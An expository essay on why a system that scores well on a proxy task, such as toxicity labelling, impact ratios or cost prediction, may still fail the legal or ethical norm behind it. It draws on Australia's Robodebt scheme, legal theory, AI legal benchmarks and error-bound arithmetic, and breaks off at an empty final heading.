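# When a system that classifies well complies with the rule behind the classification

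## Proxy tasks and the norms they stand in for

A proxy task is a task with scorable answers, such as labelling or ranking, that people use in place of checking a norm directly. A norm is a legal, ethical or institutional rule about what someone must, may or must not do. For example, an employer must not reject an applicant because of her sex. Companies, hospitals and public agencies test automated systems on proxy tasks and often treat a good score as evidence of compliance. Compliance means meeting every condition in the norm, including any conditions on reasons and procedure. A good score is sometimes sound evidence of this, but that depends on how the task relates to the norm, which the score does not measure.

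### Three cases

News publishers can use Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to score the toxicity of reader comments from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, passed in 2017, required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, but many rude comments are legal.

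Suppose a hiring tool sends 30 of 100 male applicants and 27 of 100 female applicants on to interview. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9. That is above the four-fifths mark long used in US practice as a rough screen. An auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing what the job is. But according to Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. The ratio also doesn't show why the tool rejected any particular woman. A tool that rejected some women for being women, and selected other women to make up the numbers, could produce the same 0.9.

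In the medical case, programmes give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are few, so health systems use algorithms to rank patients, often by predicted spending (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*). The ethical aim is to reach the patients who would benefit most. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that one such algorithm favoured White patients over equally sick Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the algorithm had predicted costs equally well for both groups. This makes it an unusually clear example of a system that succeeded at its task but failed to meet the norm, though the finding comes from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation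 for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats from the original study.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A system that assigns cases to categories | Software that marks each comment "toxic" or "not toxic" |
| Label | The recorded answer for a case in a dataset, against which people score the system's output | "Reconvicted within five years: yes" |
| False positive | A case that the classifier flags and should not | It flags a polite comment as toxic |
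| False negative | A case that the classifier should flag and misses | It lets through an insult in coded language |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that deserved the flag | Of 100 flagged comments, 80 are toxic: 80% |
| Base rate | The share of all cases that belong to the category | One comment in 100 is toxic: 1% |

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches and *f* for the share of harmless comments that it wrongly flags. Then

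precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a test set of 100,000 comments, half of them toxic, it flags 45,000 correctly and 2,500 wrongly, for a precision of about 95%. On a site where 1% of 100,000 comments are toxic, the same classifier flags 900 correctly and 4,950 wrongly, for a precision of about 15%. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such comments on a given site are toxic.

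All of these quantities also depend on which answers count as correct, which in practice the labels determine. The labels don't settle how well a measurement supports the claims people make about what it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. A typing test can be good evidence that someone types fast but almost no evidence that she would run an office well. The concept comes from psychological testing, where, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test. Two common problems are that the test leaves out part of the attribute and that the scores depend on something else, such as familiarity with the test software.

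*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from hiring. A model accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. The employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The model's accuracy supports the forecast, but the employer needs separate evidence that a short predicted stay indicates poor diligence and that poor diligence justifies rejection.

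They support this with a short formal argument. Let *O* be everything on record, including how long people stayed, and *Z* the hidden attribute, here diligence. Any account of how the two relate, *q*(*z* | *o*), can be multiplied by the distribution of the records, *p*(*o*), to give a joint distribution *p*(*o*)*q*(*z* | *o*). Summing this over all values of *z* gives *p*(*o*) again, whichever account one chose. So an account on which people leave early because they lack diligence and an account on which they leave because of bad managers can fit the records equally well. Collecting more records of the same kind won't help us choose between them, which requires a different kind of evidence or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

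### Why people use proxies

Evaluators score the proxy mostly because the correct judgment under the norm is hard to obtain. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y\** for the target that decision-makers care about and *Y* for the observed proxy. Its examples show how routine the substitution is: supervisors' reviews stand in for job performance, re-arrest for recidivism, and loan default for creditworthiness.

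Time is one obstacle. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes an actuary who wants to help a parole board choose prisoners who will not reoffend. She has to wait five years to learn whether a released prisoner was reconvicted, and even then she does not know who reoffended, since some offenders escape detection and courts convict some innocent people. Cost is another obstacle. No court or panel of lawyers could rule on as many comments as Perspective handled in its busiest period, when it answered 500 million requests a day, free of charge and in about a tenth of a second each.

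Some outcomes are never observed. An employer sees the work of the people it hired but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. In child welfare, the decision itself changes the outcome, because a family's later record looks better if an investigation brings them help. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that a model trained on those records without allowing for the effect of investigation will screen out families who would have benefited from services.

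People may also disagree about what the norm requires. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that it is understood in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. A current example from US employment law is disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group more heavily and lacks adequate justification. Burrows defends it as a crucial protection for qualified workers. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions within the Justice Department, concluded in June that the EEOC's guidelines on it embody an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These disagreements don't change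 the value of an impact ratio, which is much of its appeal. Jacobs and Wallach object that arguments over fairness formulas are often arguments about values, and that the mathematics makes them harder for the people most affected to follow.

Habit helps keep a proxy in use. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective became the standard measure of toxicity partly because so many earlier studies had used it, so anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for the service, but Perspective's scores will remain in benchmarks and in the training data that developers filtered with it.

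Using a proxy can still be reasonable. Mukundan and colleagues offer a favourable case, the detection of diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the eye, in which the scored task comes very close to what matters. Doctors define the condition clinically, it leaves visible signs on the retina, and ophthalmologists supplied the reference labels. But the evidence covers only detection, and a clinic that wanted to base referrals or treatment on the output would need further evidence.

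### Proxy discrimination and model error

The word "proxy" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Proxy discrimination occurs when a system uses an innocent-looking variable in place of one it should not use. In Tschantz's example, a lender's model predicts loan default from zip code, which serves as a proxy for race, an attribute the lender must leave out. The two most important elements of his analysis are how accurately the variable can recreate the forbidden attribute and whether it influences the output. He explicitly sets aside the other kind of proxy, as when the parole board's actuary predicts reconviction because she cannot observe reoffending.

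Proxy discrimination concerns a model's inputs, while a proxy task concerns the answer the model is built to give. Either problem can occur alone. A hospital could remove every variable correlated with race and still rank patients by cost instead of medical need. Another hospital could label its data with a perfect measure of medical need and still use a model that treats postcodes as a substitute for race.

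Ordinary model error is different again: it is failure at the proxy task itself. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. That was a model error, because the sentence is not rude by Jigsaw's definition or anyone else's. When a platform removes a comment that really is rude but breaks no law or house rule, the classifier has made no error at its task. With *Ŷ* for the model's prediction, and for outcomes that one can put on a numerical scale, the two parts separate neatly:

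*Ŷ* − *Y\** = (*Ŷ* − *Y*) + (*Y* − *Y\**).

The first bracket is model error, which is all that an accuracy score measures. The second is the distance between the label and the target, which a better model does not change.

Adding a variable to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy while worsening its predictions of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest, but worsens its predictions of crime if neighbourhood has little to do with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove a general condition for models whose prediction is linear in the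 added variable. If the variable correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, with the other inputs held fixed, leaving it out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome.

A test on criminal justice data used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. Its serious limitation is that nobody has a record of who actually reoffended, so reoffending had to be simulated. The model without neighbourhood did better when the simulated link between neighbourhood and offending was negative, and worse when the link was sufficiently positive. The arrest data cannot be used to check which of these holds in the real county, so it has to be assumed. The conventional advice to use all available data still holds in one situation, when labels differ from the truth only by independent random noise.

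### Where the gap opens

Testing specialists treat validation as a chain of inferences that runs from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real setting, and from there to a decision. When the claim is that a system complies with a norm, someone must also state the norm beforehand, and someone must act on the decision afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the check to what is claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. A mismatch can arise at any step, from stating the norm to acting on the decision.

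- Someone misstates the norm. The UK's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in during a one-month window. As Jacobs and Wallach recount from a Human Rights Watch report, a person who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and received less benefit as a result. The addition was correct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, find the same haste in machine learning, where researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to an instrument without writing down a precise definition in between.

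- The labels record something else. Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to drive people away. Its instructions to annotators, Hartmann and colleagues found, allowed the label if either condition held. A model that matched those labels perfectly would be applying a broader standard than the published one.

- The number is not the legal test. An employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact may still defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity, in the National Law Review's summary of the standard. No ratio of selection rates can establish either of those things.

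- The system does not act on the right judgment. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark of unspoken social norms for AI agents that plan physical tasks, contains 1,650 trials in which the agent received no hint about the norm. In 779 of them the agent reached its goal and broke the norm on the way. Many of those agents had simply failed to recognise that a norm applied, so the trials with a specific cue are more telling: compliance rose from 24.7% to 63.8%, which still leaves more than a third of trials in breach.

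- The test does not resemble use. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when the researchers tested them alone. People who consulted the models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used whatever resources they normally would, partly because they gave the models incomplete information and did not consistently follow the advice that came back.

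## Writing down what the norm requires

A norm often states several conditions in a sentence or two, and anyone checking a system against it has to separate them first. Under an invented school rule, for example, a head teacher may suspend a pupil who has deliberately assaulted another pupil, except in self-defence, if suspension is a proportionate response. The head teacher must hear the pupil before deciding and must give the parents written reasons. The school must also not suspend pupils of one ethnic group more readily than others for the same behaviour.

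Suppose the school buys software that marks incident reports that describe an assault. Teachers have labelled 1,000 old reports to test it. Those labels cover one of the rule's nine conditions, or elements.

| Element | In the school rule | Can a label on the incident report capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The head teacher | Yes, if the report names the person who decided |
| Conduct covered | Suspending a pupil | Yes, though the school may not record a pupil sent home "to cool off" |
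| Triggering facts | An assault on another pupil | Yes, as far as the report is accurate |
| Exceptions | Self-defence | Only if the report covers what happened beforehand and the labeller looked for it |
| Balancing | Suspension is proportionate | Partly: the label records one person's judgment |
| Mental state | The pupil acted deliberately | Partly, by inference from behaviour |
| Procedure owed | The head teacher hears the pupil before deciding | No, this needs a record of its own |
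| Reasons owed | The parents get the real reasons in writing | No, and even the letter cannot prove that its reasons were the real ones |
| Effects across groups | Equal treatment for the same behaviour | No, someone has to compare many cases |

A quick way to find the elements is to change one fact at a time and see whether the answer under the norm changes. The answer changes if the other pupil threw the first punch, so self-defence is an element, but the day of the fight makes no difference. One also needs to know who has to prove each element, and what follows when nobody can. If witnesses disagree about who started the fight, the result may depend entirely on whether the school must disprove self-defence or the pupil must prove it.

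Because a decision has to meet every element, a high score on one of them puts only a ceiling on compliance. Write *p*ᵢ for the share of decisions that meet element *i*, and *P* for the share that meet them all. Then

1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ *P* ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ.

The upper limit holds because every decision that meets all the elements also meets the one that fails most often. The lower limit is the worst case, in which each failure falls on a different decision, so the failures add up. Suppose that in 96 of 100 suspensions the pupil had committed an assault, and that in 70 of them the head teacher heard the pupil first. Between 66 and 70 suspensions meet both elements. If nobody kept a record of the hearings, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 96.

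### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. Justice Murphy describes how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme's software divided each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software sent the person a letter asking for an explanation. If the person did not supply enough payslips or bank statements by the deadline, the software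 treated the average as their actual income and issued a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual total is $13,000, so her average is $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, a benefit of $500 falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The software applies her average income to the 13 fortnights on benefits and calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each, a debt of $2,600, when she actually owes nothing.

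Averaging can go wrong even for someone who is on benefits all year, because it keeps total income the same but not the total benefit due. It is reliable only for people whose earnings are steady. A person who earns $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose one fortnight's full benefit of $500. Averaged to $1,000 a fortnight, the same earnings reduce the benefit by $450 twice, which creates a false debt of $400. A person who earns $200 and then nothing should lose $50, but averaging produces no reduction.

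The government gave up the legal argument in November 2019, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. It agreed to court orders that found "no probative material" for the assumption that she had earned her annual income equally across the fortnights (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*). According to a court document from the case, published by Victoria Legal Aid, the Commonwealth could have obtained information from her employer before raising the debt but did not.

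The general declaration in the 2021 judgment is a good example of a norm broken into elements. A decision that someone owed a debt was invalid if four conditions were all met. The person's benefit depended on fortnightly income. The government assumed the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported. It based that assumption solely on tax office data, with no evidence of steady earnings or other support. And it calculated the fortnightly figure by averaging income over a longer period.

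The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could call witnesses, examined in more detail how the scheme came about. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) restates the Royal Commission's main conclusions that the scheme did not follow the Social Security Act's method of calculating income and, as a separate fault, that its results were frequently inaccurate. The table compares the law that applied to the debts with what the scheme did.

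| Element | What social security law required | What the averaging did | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The department had to be satisfied that a debt existed before demanding it | Treated the average as true unless the recipient disproved it | The department's own finding |
| Triggering fact | A payment above the person's entitlement, given that fortnight's income | Compared reported income with an equal share of a longer period's total | What the person earned in the fortnight |
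| Evidence | Material capable of supporting the income figure | Used the tax office total alone | Payslips, employer records or any sign of steady earnings |
| Amount | The payment received minus the entitlement | Recalculated the entitlement from the assumed income | The right amount, unless earnings were steady |
| Mental state | None for the debt, but a separate finding of failure to report for a penalty | Led to an added 10% penalty in Amato's case | The finding behind the penalty |
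| Procedure | Notice of the debt and access to review | Sent letters, then a notice that mentioned review | A realistic chance to answer, for people who could not find years-old payslips |
| Reasons | A ground capable of showing a debt | Relied on a mismatch between two figures | Any reason to think the mismatch meant under-reporting |
| Effects across groups | No separate test in the debt provision | Assumed steady earnings for everyone | The irregular earnings of students and casual workers |

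The requirement for a penalty comes from Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The entry on groups follows The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission. He notes that students fare particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The table has no row for weighing an overpayment against other considerations, because overpayments automatically became debts. A test of the scheme would need separate cases for each row.

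A test of the software's arithmetic would have missed almost all of this, because the software could divide by 26 correctly and still produce an invalid debt. The government asserted at least $1.763 billion in such debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

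The mental-state row changes when the question is about the officials rather than the debts. Someone could owe a debt after an honest mistake, but misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong, depends on whether officials knew of the unlawfulness or recklessly ignored it. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence of actual knowledge. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that new evidence emerged through the Royal Commission, and that in June 2026 the court set aside the earlier settlement and approved one that included a misfeasance claim and provided $475 million in compensation. That claim needed evidence of what officials had read and been told, which the debts themselves could not provide.

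### Unclear edges, generalisations and timing

Even a carefully written element has unclear edges. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in a 1958 essay and returned to it in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that no drafting can remove such doubts, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and haven't decided what they want done about a case until it arises. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children in toy electric cars. Someone then has to decide, because the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle the question.

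Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, replied that even the plain cases depend on the rule's purpose. He asked whether a ban on vehicles in the park would stop veterans from mounting a working army truck there as a war memorial. On Hart's view, a labeller can mark the central cases from the words alone and send the doubtful ones to someone with authority to decide, but on Fuller's view the labeller needs to know the rule's purpose in every case.

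Australian social security law counts income in the fortnight in which it is "first earned, derived or received", but it was unclear when a casual worker "earns" a wage. Matthew Chaplin, a casual worker, had under-reported his pay while receiving Youth Allowance in 2014 and 2015, though nobody suggested that he meant to obtain money he wasn't due. A tribunal decided that he earned his pay on Sunday, the end of his working week. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025), two Federal Court of Australia judges writing jointly rejected that view. They held that a casual worker earns pay on becoming legally entitled to it, usually at the end of each hour, day or shift, depending on the contract.

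For some of Chaplin's pay, the records did not show which of two fortnights he had worked in. His lawyers argued that the department should leave that pay out. The judges held that it counted in the fortnight when he received it. Anyone who labelled old payslips with "the fortnight in which the income counts" before July 2025 would have had to guess at both answers.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer described a problem that remains even when a rule's wording is clear. A restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy the diners. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in people who shout into their phones. Like any generalisation, the rule sometimes fails to serve its justification. Schauer argued that it operates as a rule only if people follow it in those cases too. A doorman who admits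 every calm-looking dog is judging which dogs would annoy the diners instead of applying the ban.

Norms contain proxies for their purposes, so a system can breach a norm by pursuing its purpose directly. The Australian Parliament chose fortnightly income as a guide to who needs help, though it is an imperfect one. Software that measured hardship perfectly and paid people accordingly would break the Act whenever the statutory test gave a different result. Income averaging also relied on a generalisation, that people earn at a steady rate, but officials adopted it without Parliament's authority.

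The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), distinguished rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers set the limit before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counted as excessive. Rules take more work to write, since somebody has to investigate in advance, while standards take more work to apply, since drivers, police and courts have to work out the answer each time.

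A rule is cheaper than a standard once the number of cases exceeds *W*/*s*, where *W* is the extra cost of writing the rule and *s* is the saving on deciding each later case. If the rule costs an extra $1 million to draft and saves $50 a case, it becomes cheaper after 20,000 cases. Kaplow's argument concerns cost and behaviour as well as clarity, since people are more likely to obey a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. It explains why agencies that make hundreds of thousands of similar decisions want rules.

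Writing down what a norm requires does not settle who has the authority to do so. A developer who automates a standard has to decide in advance what it requires, whether or not anyone has authorised a rule. The Robodebt Royal Commission found that the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither income averaging nor the legal problem with it, although the Department of Social Services had already advised that this use of averaging was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled that department's officers while they prepared the submission.

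### Three strengths of compliance

Once the elements of the norm are written down, one can say how much of it a claim of compliance covers. The weakest claim is that the system's outcomes match the norm in the cases someone has tested. A stronger claim is that they would match in every case the norm applies to, tested or not. The strongest adds that the system, or the people using it, reached those outcomes on the grounds and by the procedure the norm requires.

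Matching on the seen cases is enough when there are no others. In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund everything it had collected on averaged debts, which is a closed list of payments that an auditor can check. At the time of the first settlement, it had refunded $707.9 million out of about $751 million, so the promise was about 94% fulfilled. It would make no difference whether clerks or a program had worked out the refunds, as long as each person got the right amount.

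An ordinary speed limit requires the right outcome in every case, whatever the road or weather, but doesn't require any particular reason for keeping to it. A van with a speed limiter therefore complies if the limiter always works. Test results alone can't quite establish that it does. A device with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still get through 1,000 randomly chosen trials without a failure about one time in 20, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Over 500,000 trips, that rate would mean 1,500 breaches. If the trials included no steep hills, they give no direct evidence about steep hills.

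The rule against rejecting an applicant because of her sex requires an employer to decide on the right grounds, so an employer can have a respectable selection rate and still break it. The school rule requires both the right grounds and the right procedure. The power to demand repayment of a benefit also requires both, because the department needs evidence of a debt before it can validly demand repayment.

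Tests of legal AI mostly check how well a model classifies. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on the use of language models in law. Studies of compliance typically asked a model for a yes or no. Of the studies that predicted court judgments, 96% treated the job as classification and 25% included a reasoning task. In one experiment from the review, a model had to decide whether online posts met any of 11 definitions of hate speech. It classified the posts well, but it performed worse and fabricated more when it also had to explain its answers. The experimenters acknowledged that simple prompts may account for part of that.

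A badly built test can make a model appear to predict court decisions when it does not. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) discusses a review by Medvedeva and colleagues, which found that most papers claiming to predict court decisions had given the model text from the final judgment, including the verdict. The few that did predict outcomes reported much lower accuracy. These results come from older models and are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but a newer model given the verdict would not be predicting it either.

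Kuzma's *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* makes the most general criticism. It treats a legal answer as a whole record: the sources and their ranking, the exceptions, the burdens of proof, the procedure, the dates and the conclusion. Scoring only the conclusion discards the rest. Many records lead to the same conclusion, so a correct answer does not show that the argument was acceptable. Kuzma proposes 14 criteria for judging the record and applies the framework qualitatively to known failures of legal AI. This shows that a good answer can conceal a bad argument, but not how often that happens.

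In Chaplin's case, the department and the tribunal both arrived at a debt of $806.16, but the tribunal did so by wrongly reasoning that he earned all his pay on Sundays. A benchmark that checked only the final figure would have marked the tribunal's answer correct, even though the same reasoning could put another worker's wages in the wrong fortnight.

### Whether equal outcomes are enough

One objection to this focus on grounds and procedure is that people care about outcomes, such as whether they have to pay, keep their benefits or get the job. On this view, if a system produces exactly the same outcomes as a lawful process would, nobody is worse off, and insisting on the process looks like a waste of money that could have improved outcomes.

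The Commonwealth used a version of this argument in the Robodebt litigation. It argued that some people really had owed the money, so it could keep what it had collected from them through invalid demands. Justice Murphy thought the defence had poor prospects. The government could still prove any real debts and collect them properly, which would give people natural justice (the right to a fair process) and a chance to challenge the new claim. The Commonwealth had also prepared no evidence of such debts for most of the class. The case settled, so the court made no final ruling on the defence.

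However, the courts have not treated every flaw in the process as invalidating a later decision based on proper evidence. In Chaplin, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal despite the tribunal's legal errors, because the judges concluded that no other decision was reasonably open on the evidence. In the 2021 class action, some people's debts rested on payslips and bank statements they had sent in after receiving a Robodebt letter. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful scheme had tainted these debts too. Justice Murphy considered the argument weak, and about 202,000 of roughly 648,000 class members received no money from that settlement.

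Process can matter even when it doesn't change the result, contrary to what the results-only argument assumes. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that pupils suspended without an adequate hearing were entitled to nominal damages of up to one dollar for the denial of the hearing, even if the suspensions were justified. The schools had a separate duty to provide an adequate hearing, and they breached it. The award is small because it measures the loss that follows from the breach, whereas a person checking compliance wants to know whether there was a breach.

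The premise that outcomes are equal is also hard to check, because someone has to know the correct outcomes, and the procedure is often how people find them out. A Robodebt recipient with the right payslips could show that the average was wrong. When a person did not answer, the department had no comparable evidence, and a test that counted silence as agreement would have scored the debt as correct. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that wherever government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain the process in plain language, and outside experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. All of these measures make errors easier to find, whatever their value in themselves.

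Equal outcomes amount to compliance for some norms, such as the refund promise or the speed limit, but not for norms that require a hearing, a reason or a finding. Critics who think such a norm is badly designed can argue for removing the hearing. Until someone with the authority changes the norm, a system that skips the hearing is in breach.

### When the law authorises a proxy

It is fair to compare software with human officials, who also estimate, presume and round off, but the comparison doesn't excuse Robodebt. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, officials had averaged income before the scheme, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other information to support the figure. LSJ reports that the automated scheme effectively moved the burden of proof onto recipients. Averaging without that support was still a problem when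 officials did it themselves, and the official list of programmes that made up Robodebt begins with a manual one, from April 2015.

A second Australian practice is a cleaner test. From the early 1990s until December 2020, officials calculated some benefits by "income apportionment", which spreads a wage over the days of the pay period it covers. Suppose a worker receives $700 for seven days, three of them in one benefit fortnight and four in the next. Apportionment puts $300 in the first fortnight and $400 in the second. If the worker did all the shifts in the last four days, apportionment puts only $300 in the wrong fortnight, and only one fortnight too early, whereas Robodebt could move wages by months.

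The smaller error did not make the practice lawful. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) describes the historical practice as generally unlawful. It estimates that the practice potentially affected about 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and held by about 3 million people. These decisions were routine for three decades, but neither long use nor reasonable accuracy authorised the proxy.

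Parliament then authorised it. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) validates past decisions that would have been invalid merely because they used apportionment, and expressly excludes Robodebt's averaging. For decisions made from then on about income from before 7 December 2020, it generally ranks three methods by the information available:

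1. If the decision-maker can identify the benefit period in which the person earned the income, it counts there.
2. If not, but the decision-maker can identify the pay period, apportionment applies.
3. If neither is possible, the income counts in the benefit period in which the person received it.

This is roughly what a properly authorised proxy looks like. Parliament named the substitute, limited it to cases in which better information is missing, and put the options in order. A system that went straight to apportionment when the payslips showed the exact shifts would breach the Act, even though the Act provides for apportionment. Courts can also authorise a fallback by interpreting a statute, as the judges did for Chaplin's undated pay. Evidence in a particular case may also justify an inference. For example, the 2021 declaration did not rule out averaging where there was evidence that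 someone had probably earned a constant wage.

One can reasonably object that Parliament changed the law to fit the practice. According to a Parliament of Australia committee report, the bill's stated purpose was to provide a method that "better accords with" how officials had administered the Act. The validation took effect on 5 December 2025 and treats the affected decisions as having always been valid, while preserving certain existing legal claims. An evaluator who had listed the elements correctly that November would have marked many of these decisions as breaches, but the list would have been out of date by the end of December. The written statement of a norm therefore needs a date and a note of which decisions the current version covers.

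## Checking what the labels record

Once an evaluator has written down the elements of a norm, the next step is to find out what question the labellers answered. A column headed "violation" may hold court rulings, moderators' decisions, crowd workers' opinions, or verdicts a program computed from several factual answers. A system can match any of these labels closely and still classify cases wrongly under the norm.

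### Two errors that add up or cancel

For any case, let *D* be the system's output, *L* the label and *N* the norm's verdict, meaning the answer that a correct application of the norm would give. If *D* and *N* differ, the label cannot match both of them, so either the system disagrees with the label or the label disagrees with the norm. It follows that

P(*D* ≠ *N*) ≤ P(*D* ≠ *L*) + P(*L* ≠ *N*).

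The same reasoning holds for the other pairs. If *L* and *N* differ, *D* must differ from at least one of them, so P(*L* ≠ *N*) ≤ P(*D* ≠ *L*) + P(*D* ≠ *N*). If *D* and *L* differ, *N* must differ from at least one of them. Rearranging these two gives a lower limit, and the full result is

|P(*D* ≠ *L*) − P(*L* ≠ *N*)| ≤ P(*D* ≠ *N*) ≤ P(*D* ≠ *L*) + P(*L* ≠ *N*).

The system's error rate under the norm is at most the sum of its error rate on the labels and the labels' own error rate, and at least the difference between them. Suppose a system disagrees with 2% of the labels, and 10% of the labels are wrong under the norm. Then the system gets between 8% and 12% of cases wrong under the norm. If its developers halve its errors on the labels, that range narrows to between 9% and 11%.

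An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Of 10,000 posts, 900 are toxic, and 100 of those are also illegal. The labels record toxicity, but the norm is to remove illegal posts and leave the rest up. The labels are therefore wrong about 800 posts, or 8% of the total.

| What the classifier flags | Accuracy on the toxicity labels | Accuracy about illegality | Illegal posts removed | Lawful posts removed |
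|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 toxic posts | 100% | 92% | 100 | 800 |
| The 100 illegal posts and 100 lawful toxic ones | 93% | 99% | 100 | 100 |
| All 900 toxic posts and 700 harmless ones | 93% | 85% | 100 | 1,500 |
| Nothing | 91% | 99% | 0 | 0 |

The classifier with the perfect score removes 900 posts, 800 of which it should have left alone. A team that chose between the first two classifiers by their scores on the labels would pick the one that complies less well with the rule, since it makes eight times as many wrongful removals.

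The two classifiers that score 93% differ in where they make their mistakes. With only two possible answers, a system that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so

P(*D* ≠ *N*) = P(*D* ≠ *L*) + P(*L* ≠ *N*) − 2P(*D* ≠ *L* and *L* ≠ *N*).

All 700 of the second classifier's disagreements with the labels fall on posts with a wrong label, so its error rate is 7% + 8% − 14% = 1%. None of the third classifier's disagreements fall on those posts, so its error rate is 7% + 8% = 15%. Both classifiers get the same score on the labels, so that score can't be used to tell them apart.

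The last row shows how accuracy can mislead. Because illegal posts are rare, a classifier that removes nothing is 99% accurate about illegality. Even with perfect labels, an evaluator therefore needs to count missed violations and wrongful removals separately.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

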